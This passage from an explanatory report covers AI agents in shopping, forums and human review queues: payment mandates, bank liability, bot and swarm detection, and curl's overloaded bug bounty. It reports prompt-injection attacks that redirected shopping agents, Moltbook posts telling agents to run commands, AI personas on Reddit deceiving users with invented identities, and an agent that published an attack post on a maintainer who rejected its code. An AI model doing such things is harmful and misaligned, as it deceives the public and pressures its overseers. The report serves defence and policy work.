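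Birch expects agents to be much less forgiving than people about a misspelt web address or a missing tax number, but early tests were less encouraging. In August 2025 the security company Guardio asked Perplexity's Comet to buy an Apple Watch on a fake Walmart site. In some runs Comet treated the site as suspicious or handed the checkout to the user, but in others it entered the saved card details and completed the purchase.

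Agents quickly got better at resisting hidden instructions in 2025. Anthropic reported in August that attacks on its Chrome agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November it reported a success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, though in a different test. Agents now run newer models, so these figures show the past trend rather than the current risk. Even at a 1% success rate, a planted review that 10,000 agents read could redirect about 100 of them.

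### What banks have seen and what they fear

On 22 September 2026 six banks warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of private data. The banks were NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank (Reuters, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026).

The banks said customers were enthusiastic about shopping agents, but worried that an agent might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam. Customers also didn't know whom to turn to if something went wrong. At the payment stage, an agent might ask for card details and type them straight into a website, or steer its user towards a payment method with weaker protection.

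The banks plan to ask policymakers for several things:

- disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction
- more openness about how agents make decisions
- safeguards for customers' data
- freedom for customers and shops to choose among services that work together

Banks also want each purchase to carry a record that an auditor could check, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). The record would cover what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave the agent, and what happened before and after payment.

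The warning is about what could happen, and Reuters gives no count of frauds by agents. Banks also have a commercial interest in the matter. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that payment companies were already moving ahead with the technology when the banks published their principles. Still, the proposed record would help with Ben's order, because it would show that he never asked for a new address.

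A month later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that large US banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a password, though this broke most banks' rules. Some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. Many banks couldn't tell whether the customer had directed the activity, the same problem the shop has with its three orders.

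Most of these claims came from unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley told Mills that it hadn't observed rogue agents on its platforms, although it had begun blocking outside agents. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) calls the most alarming claims unverified. The changes to banks' rules are better established. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that big banks commonly let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

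A shoe shop can't copy that rule, because an order it can't charge for is worthless. The shop needs a way to accept some payments from agents.

### Signed proof of what the customer asked for

Unlike Web Bot Auth, a payment mandate shows what the customer wanted because the customer signs it. Several companies are building systems that use mandates or something similar.

- **Visa:** Birch describes the Trusted Agent Protocol and a directory of agents, which are meant to help shops tell verified agents from other automated traffic.
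- **Mastercard:** Only registered agents can pay through Agent Pay. They use network tokens, which stand in for the card number. A related system, Verifiable Intent, is meant to trace each of an agent's actions back to the customer's explicit consent.
- **Google:** Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a customer who is present signs the finished cart. A customer who will be away signs limits in advance.

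The schemes differ in detail. A purchase that combined their main features would go like this:

1. Ana asks her assistant for size 42 trail shoes. Her phone shows the limits: one pair, at most $100, delivered to her home, within 24 hours.
2. She approves with her fingerprint, and the phone signs the limits with a private key. This is the mandate.
3. The card network gives the assistant a token in place of Ana's card number. Only this assistant can use it.
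4. The assistant finds a pair for $92. The shop signs a description of the cart, including the price and the delivery address.
5. The shop's payment provider checks Ana's signature, compares the cart with her limits, and confirms that nobody has used the mandate before.
6. Ana's bank receives the token and proof of the mandate, adds what it knows about her card, and approves the payment or asks her to confirm it.
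7. The shop and the bank keep the signed records in case of a dispute.

The thief's agent would fail at step 5, because a stolen card number doesn't include the key on the owner's phone. Ben's order would fail there too, because the new address isn't in his mandate. Neither check depends on how the agent moved the mouse or how long it browsed.

A fake shop could still pass the check if its cart fell within the mandate's limits, though the token would keep it from reusing the card number elsewhere. A thief could also try to add a stolen card to his own agent, so the bank has to verify the cardholder carefully when the card is added. A mandate protects Ana less when its limits are broad. If she authorises "anything I need, up to $500 a month", a redirected agent could buy many things she doesn't want without breaking those limits.

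Birch mainly objects that registration with a card network isn't portable, legally recognised proof of who is behind the agent and what that person authorised. Birch would build such proof on Europe's digital identity system. Verifiable Intent addresses part of this problem, but a record that works only within one network won't help a shop with its other payments.

The number of competing protocols is a more immediate problem. IXOPAY's *What the payments industry is telling us about trust in agentic commerce* counts about half a dozen and warns that a shop supporting one may not see purchases made through another. IXOPAY sells payment management software, so it benefits from this complexity. But *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents.

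The schemes have reached real shops, though mostly on a small scale so far. Birch reports that Visa announced live agent payments in Europe in July with more than 30 banks and merchants, and that Mastercard says all its European issuers can now take part. Trusted Agents' *The Agentic Shift* describes a Santander and Mastercard pilot in which an agent bought a T-shirt within preset limits. These launches show that the technology works, but not yet that it reduces fraud.

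### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

For card purchases, IXOPAY argues that the risk falls on merchants by default. Banks won't share it until they can verify the customer's identity, intent and authorisation within the payment itself. The likely outcome depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | What a mandate would change |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's agent used a stolen card | The shop, unless the bank verified the cardholder | The shop could refuse the order |
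| Ana's agent bought the wrong shoes within her limits | Ana, unless she can return them | It would support the shop in a dispute |
| Ana's agent went beyond her limits | Unsettled between Ana, the shop and the agent's operator | It would prove that she hadn't agreed |
| A fake shop took the payment | The fake shop's payment provider if Ana's dispute succeeds, otherwise Ana | Little, if the order fitted her limits |

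US banks have taken a firmer position on agents that use a customer's bank login. Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, treat an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", as Faisal (2026) reports in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. Citi's new terms go further, making customers responsible even when someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026) in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) lists Bank of America among the banks giving such warnings. Two months earlier, Bank of America was one of the six banks worried that customers didn't know whether they were protected.

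These terms may not settle the matter in the US, where customers can't sign away the protections of Regulation E. The regulation limits a customer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, including debit card payments. It doesn't cover transfers by a person the customer gave access to, unless the customer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorised. A bank can argue that an agent with the customer's password falls under the exception. The customer can answer that software isn't a person, or that they gave access to the agent and not to the outsider who hijacked it.

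Lawyers expect disputes over agents to test consumer protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is already examining whether banks' terms unfairly shift losses caused by agents to customers.

Before accepting mandates, a shop can ask its payment provider to state in the contract who pays if a signed order turns out to be fraudulent, rather than wait for the courts to decide. If the shop still pays, a mandate should lower an order's fraud score but not replace the score.

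## Moderating posts and votes when some accounts are agents

Posts and votes come with no proof of who wanted them, unlike a payment, for which a customer can sign a mandate. Still, a reader who sees forty members of a running forum praise a shoe will probably assume they are forty runners who like it, and a site that ranks posts by votes depends on the same assumption.

Platforms look for fake participants by examining individual accounts for signs of automation and by comparing accounts for signs that somebody is secretly running them together.

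### Judging one account at a time

Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University launched in 2014 as BotOrNot, is the best-known tool for judging whether an individual account is a bot. It computed more than a thousand measurements from a Twitter account's public data, such as how often and when it posted, what words it used and who its followers were. A model trained on accounts that people had labelled as human or bot then used these measurements to score the account. In 2017 the team used this method to estimate that 9–15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots.

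Other researchers then found serious errors in the scores. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020), Rauchfleisch and Kaiser spent three months tracking the scores of 4,134 accounts that they already knew to be human or automated. The scores were imprecise, especially for German accounts, and the same account could score above a threshold at one time and below it at another. Even very cautious thresholds produced both false positives and false negatives.

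Even modest error rates make a count of bots unreliable, as they do a search for rare agents. If a tenth of accounts are bots, and a tool catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of people, more than a third of the accounts it flags belong to people.

Language models weaken this approach further. An agent can write varied posts, fill in a believable profile and stay quiet at night. The label also means less than it did, because an account can belong to a real person who leaves some of the writing to an assistant. A platform has better evidence than Botometer had because it can see devices and network addresses, but that evidence shows only how an account connects, not whose opinion it posts.

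### Looking for accounts that act alike

The second approach doesn't need to settle whether any one account is automated. It usually works like this:

1. The platform picks a trace that accounts leave, such as the exact text of posts, the links in them or the minute of posting.
2. It measures how much of that trace each pair of accounts shares.
3. It links the pairs that share far more than unrelated members would by chance.
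4. An analyst examines the clusters of linked accounts.

This method finds coordinated inauthentic behaviour even when paid workers type every word. But it relies on the operator lacking the time, or being unwilling to spend the money, to make each account different.

In this example, three pairs of accounts post on the running forum, and each account posts ten times a day for 30 days. The first pair belongs to two strangers. If their posts fall at random within 16 waking hours (960 minutes), they will post in the same minute about 10 × 10 ÷ 960 = 0.1 times a day, or about three times in the month. A script runs the second pair and posts the same advertisement from both accounts at the same moment. Agents run the third pair, and each writes its own text on its own schedule.

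| Shared over 30 days | Strangers | Scripted pair | Agent-run pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the same minute | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| Posts with identical text | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Posts praising one little-known shoe brand | 0 | 300 | 30 |

The agent-run pair's timing and text look like those of two unrelated accounts. The platform can't simply lower its threshold to catch them, because a site with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. A coincidence with odds of one in a billion would still link about 500 innocent pairs.

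The last row is different because the accounts exist to promote the brand, so agents have to praise it no matter how often they change the wording.

### What a campaign still has to share

A shared target is strong evidence of coordination only if the analyst first grouped the accounts by something else. Accounts found by searching for a brand's name will all mention the brand, and some will belong to real fans. Suppose the analyst groups 40 accounts because they share an unusual browser setup, and only one forum member in 500 ever praises the brand. On average, 0.08 accounts in a group that size would praise it by chance. If all 40 do, either somebody controls them together or something else connects them, such as a running club that the brand sponsors.

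Moderators can also link accounts through shared infrastructure, as they can with farmed accounts at sign-up, because a thousand personas may still run on a few servers. Account histories provide a third kind of evidence. A group of accounts may have registered in the same week, sat idle for months and then taken up the same subject within a few days. An operator who buys aged accounts can more easily avoid a shared registration date than hide the sudden change of interests.

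Operators can dilute the signal, but they need more accounts to do it. If praising the brand more than once a month makes an account stand out, a campaign that wants 1,000 mentions a month needs 1,000 accounts, whereas 33 would be enough if each posted one mention a day.

The harder problem is that honest people coordinate too. A strike, a product recall or a fan campaign leads many accounts to post about one subject in one afternoon, often with slogans copied from each other. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, note that operators could train their agents to copy the statistical pattern of such a movement. The paper suggests running simulated campaigns on a model of the platform to find out what its detectors miss. This is useful, but it tests a detector only against tactics its designers thought of.

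### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder and Cha's co-authors include Filippo Menczer, one of the researchers behind Botometer. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Their argument has roughly five steps:

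1. Human labour limited earlier campaigns. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and a later study detected no effect on opinions or turnout.
2. Agents remove much of that limit. One operator could run thousands of personas that find receptive communities, test many versions of a message and stay for years.
3. The personas would differ enough to escape detectors that look for similarity.
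4. People judge what is true or acceptable partly by what others seem to think, so many apparently independent voices can shift opinion without offering better evidence.
5. Platforms have weak reasons to stop this, because fake accounts raise the activity figures that bring in revenue.

Schroeder and colleagues conclude that swarms of agents could damage democratic debate by creating a false appearance of public agreement. They say the harms depend on how platforms rank posts, sell advertising and moderate.

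The first step supports the conclusion less than it may seem to. The Russian campaign may have had no measurable effect because it had too few workers, or because its posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Cheaper labour would solve only the first problem. More posts would also compete for the same amount of human attention, so a thousand personas may reach far less than a thousand times the audience of one.

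The fourth step has a precise version for votes. If *n* votes are correlated with one another by an average of *ρ*, their total is about as informative as a smaller number of independent votes:

- effective number of votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 1,000 votes and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent votes is about 10. A swarm can therefore make a count nearly worthless as a measure of opinion without controlling every vote. The formula also applies to honest agents. If a thousand members let assistants built on one model vote for them, the votes may agree without any conspiracy because the model favors the same kinds of posts each time.

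The second step was still largely a forecast in October 2026. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They sort campaigns into four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates and varies messages | Run the accounts and the campaign |
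| Coordinated personas | Maintains many distinct identities | Direct most of what the accounts do |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions | Supervise loosely |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | Set the overall aim |

They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply local knowledge and trusted accounts and models supply volume. Evidence for the lower levels already exists. One state-backed campaign produced more articles around the time it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Experiments have also produced persona-based political messages cheaply on ordinary computers, though they don't show what a whole campaign would cost.

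The mixed case, in which a real activist posts text from a campaign's model, is in some ways harder for a moderation team than the autonomous one. The activist has a genuine account, device and history, and may believe every word. The paper also warns that detectors work worst in languages with little training data, where they can miss coordinated posts and wrongly flag ordinary ones. Platforms should therefore measure their error rates separately for each language, as Botometer's German scores also suggest.

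### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the best-known field test of AI personas, University of Zurich researchers ran accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025 without the users' knowledge. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to commenters who persuade them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some claimed invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards.

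The researchers assigned each post one of three kinds of comment. The first was based only on the post. The second also used the poster's likely age, gender, politics and other traits, which another model guessed from their Reddit history. The third came from a model tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the poster's traits | 18% |
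| Based on the post alone | 17% |
| From the tuned model | 9% |
| Human baseline | 3% |

In their draft paper, the researchers reported that no user had raised the concern that AI was writing the comments. This is good evidence that the comments could pass among readers who weren't looking for AI, but weaker evidence that nobody was suspicious. The forum's rules discourage members from accusing one another of bad faith, so a suspicious reader had reason not to say so publicly.

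Reddit did better than its users at finding the accounts. It said it had detected many of them, and it banned the rest after the moderators disclosed the experiment. It didn't say which signals it had used, or whether it had recognised the accounts as one group. The experiment shows that readers can't be relied on to find such accounts, but not how well a platform can. The conditions also favoured the accounts, because the researchers checked comments before posting them and needed at most a few dozen personas.

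The persuasion figures can't show that AI is six times as persuasive as people, because the researchers didn't assign posts at random to human and AI writers. The 3% figure covers ordinary members' comments, many of them presumably brief or late, whereas the models wrote a full argument every time. A false claim to be a counsellor may also have persuaded people when the argument alone wouldn't have. And a delta records a concession made that day by someone who had asked for counterarguments, not a lasting change of mind in the general public.

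The comparison among the three AI conditions is fairer, and it suggests that tailoring a comment to the poster's traits added very little, since 18% and 17% are too close to tell apart in a study of this size. After an outcry from the moderators and users, the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

### Votes that Digg could not trust

Digg was an early link-sharing site where members' votes decided which links everyone saw. It reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed again two months later. In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that spammers had noticed within hours that Google still gave weight to links on Digg. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors', but couldn't keep up. It decided it could no longer trust the votes, comments and engagement on the site.

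Mezzell also said in the same statement that Digg had underestimated how hard it is to draw people away from communities they already belong to, and Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that Digg failed to find a market against established platforms. One user, writing on the blog Set Side B, disputed the company's account of an internet full of AI agents and complained about Digg's own heavy use of AI for moderation and summaries. Digg published no estimate of how many votes were fake, and its statement groups "AI agents and automated accounts" together. Digg's case is therefore evidence that automated abuse can contribute to a new community's failure, but it doesn't show that agents did more of the damage than scripts.

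The two explanations also reinforce each other. If a good post on a small site gets ten genuine votes, an operator with fifteen accounts can put any link above it, but on a site where good posts get 5,000 votes, the operator needs thousands of accounts. A new site has the fewest honest votes when it must convince visitors that its rankings are meaningful. Digg's links were also valuable to spammers because they might improve a page's position on Google even if nobody on Digg clicked them. A new site can remove that reward by marking links from new accounts so that search engines don't count them.

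Votes are in one respect easier to analyse than posts, because a vote consists only of an account, a target and a time, with no wording for an agent to vary. Suppose a site has 100,000 posts a month and a typical member votes on 200 of them. Two unrelated members would have voted on 200 × 200 ÷ 100,000 = 0.4 of the same posts on average. Two accounts that both promote the same 20 posts would have at least 20 in common, however randomly they spread their other votes. If each account promotes a random half of the 20, a pair still has about five in common, and the operator needs twice as many accounts to deliver the same number of votes.

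On a real site, honest members have many more votes in common than this because they all see the same popular posts, so analysts should give more weight to agreement on obscure posts. A campaign has to vote on obscure posts anyway, because its own post is obscure when it first needs votes.

Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, returned to lead a rebuild. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, the site came back in May, now as a collector of AI news.

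### Moltbook, where agents are the members

Moltbook looks like Reddit, but its members are supposed to be AI agents that people set up and instruct. *When Agents Talk* (Cheong, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines 228,684 posts by more than 39,500 accounts from the site's first seventeen days, 28 January to 13 February 2026. A language model sorted the posts into benign and harmful, then sorted the harmful ones by type. The researchers, from the security company 10a Labs, checked about 400 posts across all the categories and had a specialist review those the model flagged as malicious.

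| Category | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, such as false urgency or demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Toxic, such as insults | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Malicious, such as scams or attempts to steal credentials | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, with no type assigned | 513 | 0.22% |
| All harmful posts | 41,793 | 18.28% |

Most of the 18.28% comes from manipulative posts, the least reliable category. The reviewers disagreed with the model most often about these posts, and Cheong and colleagues warn that the category may include too many. Toxic and malicious posts together make up only 5.2%. Even the 1.48% matters, though, because many Moltbook agents can install software or run commands on their owners' computers. Some posts told agents to do this, and they appeared among ordinary discussions of tools and trading. The study measured how often agents could encounter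 such instructions but didn't test whether any obeyed them.

A few accounts produced much of the abuse. On 31 January, two accounts, probably controlled by one person, published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. If the model labelled all of these as harmful, the two accounts produced about a sixth of the study's harmful posts. Without them, the harmful share of posts would have been 15.6%.

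This was ordinary scripted flooding on a site built for agents. A limit of one post a minute would have cut 4,999 posts to one or two, whether people or agents were behind them. The bursts also came before Moltbook began requiring a CAPTCHA meant for agents. People can pass that CAPTCHA by hand or with a language model's help, so Moltbook can't keep them from posing as agents, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

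Moderators can also question an agent in a way that most human members wouldn't tolerate. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Bot-Mod, a moderator for posts that look harmless but serve a hidden aim, such as promoting a product. Bot-Mod first estimates from the post how likely each of five intentions is, then asks the agent up to three questions. After each answer, a language model calculates how probable that answer would be from an agent with each intention, and Bot-Mod updates its estimates.

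As a simplified example, suppose that, based on the post, the chance of hidden promotion is 20% and the chance of honest discussion is 80%. If a promoter is four times as likely as an honest poster to give each of three answers, the odds of promotion rise from 1:4 to 64:4, or a 94% chance. The agent doesn't have to confess, and an answer that sounds innocent can still raise the odds of promotion.

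Bot-Mod scored a composite F1 of 0.736 on agents built for the test, 22% above the best alternative, and 0.684 on kinds of cases unlike those in its training data. Those scores are too low for automatic bans, but they might help moderators decide which accounts to look at. The method can recognise only the five intentions on its list. On a site for people, an agent's operator could also ignore the questions or answer them personally.

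### What Reddit's figures can prove

Reddit now uses language models to find spam written by language models. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes a new part of the problem, in which brands plant disguised advertisements on Reddit so that chatbots will repeat them. OpenAI and Google have deals to use Reddit's content, and chatbots cite the site often, so a planted post can promote a brand even if few people read it. Schroeder and colleagues describe a political version, a pro-Kremlin network that copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently to get them into chatbots' training data.

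Reddit says it checks accounts for suspicious signals when they are created. It then uses language models to catch "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior" among accounts that get through, according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today.

In July 2026, Reddit reported that each day it prevented 23 million views of spam, removed 25,000 spam posts and comments, and cancelled nearly 2 million fake votes (Chen, 2026, *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*). It also said that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. According to Chen, this was relative to the previous three months, but Social Media Today seems to describe a change over a year, which would be a much slower improvement.

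The first figure must be Reddit's estimate of how many views the removed posts and comments would have had, because views that didn't happen can't be counted. It works out to 920 prevented views per removed post or comment. According to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*, chief executive Steve Huffman had described the same figure a month earlier as "up to" 23 million, which would make it a peak, not an average.

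The vote figure is more solid as a count of what Reddit did, but it doesn't show how much fake voting remains. If a system's recall is the share of fake votes it catches, then:

- fake votes missed = fake votes caught × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

The published figure is consistent with Reddit missing about 220,000 fake votes a day, if it catches 90% of them, or 2 million, if it catches 50%. The figure also doesn't show how many honest votes Reddit cancels by mistake. If 99% of the cancelled votes were fake, the other 1% would be 20,000 honest votes a day. A rise in removals could mean better detection or just more spam.

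The fall in exposure would be the most useful of the figures if Reddit explained how it measured exposure. If Reddit counts only spam that its systems eventually recognise, exposure could appear to fall because the systems had stopped recognising some of it. Reddit also has a commercial interest in showing a fall. PPC Land links the figures to Reddit's pitch to advertisers that the opinions on the site come from real people.

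Outsiders could learn much more from two tests. Reddit could have trained investigators examine a random sample of the accounts and votes it had left alone, and publish how many turned out to be fake. It could also let researchers run a known set of test accounts, with safeguards and without deceiving users about the accounts' identities, and report how many it caught. Numbers like these would be the easiest way to provide the public audits of platforms' detectors that Schroeder and colleagues call for. However, investigators can miss a convincing persona, and test accounts may be easier to find than other fake accounts.

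### Four rules for agents

A platform can ban agents, label them, let them post but not vote, or judge members only by what they do, whether or not they are agents. These rules differ mainly in what the platform has to find out.

| Rule | What the platform must be able to detect | What happens when it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Ban agents | Every agent, including one in its owner's browser | Honest agents leave and hidden ones stay |
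| Label agents | Agents that don't declare themselves | Readers take unlabelled posts for human ones |
| Allow posts but not votes | Whether a person or an agent cast each vote | Hidden agents keep voting |
| Judge conduct alone | Spam, deception and secret coordination | Well-disguised campaigns stay, whoever writes them |

A ban is the hardest to enforce. Detection based on pointer movements or typing may catch an agent that operates the site, but it won't catch a person who copies a chatbot's answer into the comment box. If moderators try to enforce the ban by judging prose, they will accuse people whose own writing is polished or formulaic. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people can use false accusations of being a bot to attack real speakers. A ban also shuts out people who openly use an assistant because they have little time or don't write the forum's language well. It makes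 most sense on a small forum that exists for sharing personal experience, such as a bereavement group, where members know each other and would object to any automated reply.

Labelling takes much less work for the platform as long as agents declare themselves. A signature from the agent's operator could support the label, and readers could choose to hide labelled posts. But if labelled posts lose readers, an operator who wants influence has a reason to avoid the label. The platform can also label suspicious accounts itself. Schroeder and colleagues, for example, propose optional warnings that show how likely a post is to come from a swarm. The platform should present such a label as an estimate and let the member contest it. Operators could also try to get their opponents labelled by sending false reports.

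Letting agents post but not vote protects the vote count, which is easier to corrupt than the discussion. Readers can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, at least when it doesn't rest on an invented life story, but a vote is useful only as a record of somebody's opinion. The platform can easily enforce the rule for declared agents by hiding the vote button and rejecting any votes they submit. To detect hidden agents, it has only session data and voting patterns. It can limit the damage by giving little weight to votes from accounts without a history, though that also makes newcomers' votes count for less.

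A personhood credential would cap the number of votes per person, but it couldn't stop a member's assistant from casting the vote. Whether that matters depends on what the vote is for. A member might reasonably tell an assistant how to vote in a poll on a forum's rules. But when votes are used to rank which posts are worth reading, an assistant's vote defeats the purpose if its owner hasn't read the post.

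A platform that judges accounts only by their conduct doesn't need to test whether they are human. This approach would have covered the flood on Moltbook, stealth advertising on Reddit and a vote ring on Digg, and it applies equally to paid workers. It also covers the Zurich accounts, because falsely claiming to be a trauma counsellor is deceptive whether a person or a model writes it. But a platform can't see most deception directly. It will leave up a persona that breaks no visible rule, and even a thousand such personas unless it finds that they are connected.

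A general discussion site has good reason to combine these rules. It could judge posts by conduct, require agents to declare themselves, and count votes only from accounts that it believes people are using. Nobody would be allowed to secretly run several accounts to push one cause. Penalties should depend on the evidence. A fairly weak sign of coordination can justify quietly discounting a vote, because doing so does little harm to an honest member. A ban needs at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as shared infrastructure and a shared target, and the member should be told about the ban and be able to appeal.

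The shoe shop can avoid most of this by requiring a purchase kept past the return date for each rating, as it does for its voucher. Anyone posting fifty fake ratings would then have to buy and keep fifty pairs of shoes. Ana's assistant can still draft her review.

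## Keeping reports, appeals and reviews within human capacity

When a banned forum member appeals, somebody has to read the appeal. People also read reports of abusive posts, payment disputes, security warnings and the code that strangers offer to free software projects. Most defences rely on these readers as their last layer. The effort of writing a complaint used to limit how many they received, because most people with a grievance never bothered. An agent can write a complaint in seconds, but a person still takes as long as before to read it.

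### A queue near its limit

Suppose a team can close 100 cases a day. As long as fewer than 100 arrive:

- average days from arrival to decision = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

| Cases arriving per day | Average time to close a case | Average number open |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 minutes | 1 |
| 90 | 2.4 hours | 9 |
| 99 | 24 hours | 99 |
| 120 | Keeps rising | Grows by 20 a day |

If a team can handle 100 cases a day, an increase from 90 new cases a day to 99 makes the average time to resolve a case ten times longer, because the team has little spare time to catch up after a busy hour. At 120 a day, a backlog of 200 cases builds up in ten days. If arrivals then fell back to 90, the team would need about 20 days to clear it.

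The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, handling times vary randomly around an average, and the team works through one queue around the clock. Actual delays are usually longer because teams stop work at night and large volumes of cases arrive in bursts.

Longer cases cause delays just as more cases do. If AI-written text makes each case take 10% longer to read, the team can close about 91 a day instead of 100. With 90 cases arriving each day, the average time from arrival to closure rises from 2.4 hours to 26.

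Honest agents can overload the team too. Suppose 1,800 of a large shop's parcels are late each day and one customer in 20 complains, making 90 complaints. If a tenth of the customers with late parcels let assistants like Ana's complain every time, the total rises to 261. Every complaint is true, so an abuse filter should let them all through. The shop would do better to refund the delivery charge automatically whenever its own records show a late parcel, so nobody has to complain.

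### How good reports overloaded curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations and a small team of maintainers. From 2019 it offered a bug bounty, a reward for reporting security flaws. LWN, a Linux news site, gives the rewards as $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, writes on the blog daniel.haxx.se that the project ended its bug bounty because of "AI slop". The bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and in earlier years more than 15% of reports were real. In 2025 that share fell below 5%. Someone with a 1% chance of earning $500 can expect $5 per report, which is probably more than it costs to generate one with a model.

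Stenberg tried other remedies before the bounty ended on January 31, 2026. According to LWN, a form asking reporters to declare AI use worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped, but not enough, and banned reporters could open a new account the next day.

The bad reports then largely stopped, but the overload got worse. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that almost all involved AI, and that 15–16% were real vulnerabilities. Those figures imply at least six times as many real vulnerabilities as in the same period of 2025. Each vulnerability needs a patch and a public advisory, so good reports take more work to handle than bad ones.

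The curl project accepted no security reports in July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg describes immediate relief among the maintainers and no emergencies. But a pause mostly postpones reports, and by October the maintainers again felt close to their limit. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them, according to daniel.haxx.se. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

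People passing on a model's output seem to have sent most of the 2025 flood of reports, since Stenberg suspected that the senders wanted the money. Reporters rarely name their tools, so it is unclear how many later reports an agent researched and submitted on its own.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches free software for flaws, came closer to full automation. In November, at curl's request, it sent an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and one suggested fix would have created the flaw it was meant to prevent. The findings were mostly useful, but people had to sort them, and Stenberg filed them over several days to soften the impact.

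### An agent that argued with its reviewer

Coding agents had sent matplotlib, a Python charting library, so many poor contributions that the project required a human who understood the changes to vouch for any new code. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes an account of this rule by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library.

In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun, running on the agent software OpenClaw, offered a small speed improvement. After Shambaugh closed the request, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

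Matplotlib's maintainers had set the task aside for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that writing it up took longer than making the change would have. Maintainers accept the extra work because newcomers learn from the task and may stay with the project, while a passing agent will do neither.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, but nobody can verify this account. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and wrote long posts faster than a person could.

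This case involved only one code request, which can't overload a project, but it shows that handling the aftermath of a rejection can take much longer than the review. Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine, then spent days dealing with the consequences. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. Reviewers who expect such a backlash may spend longer on each refusal, so the team can review fewer requests.

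### Complaints, appeals and payment disputes

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that passes complaints to financial companies, received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 3.2 million in 2024. According to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), 88% were about credit reports. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* quotes the bureau's explanation for the increase, which includes credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that "may act as an individual's agent". No other complaint body discussed here comes as close to reporting that agents file complaints for people. But the bureau's explanation doesn't show how much each cause contributed, and credit repair firms often use other automated systems.

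Elsewhere, the reports mostly describe people who have a chatbot write a complaint and then send it themselves:

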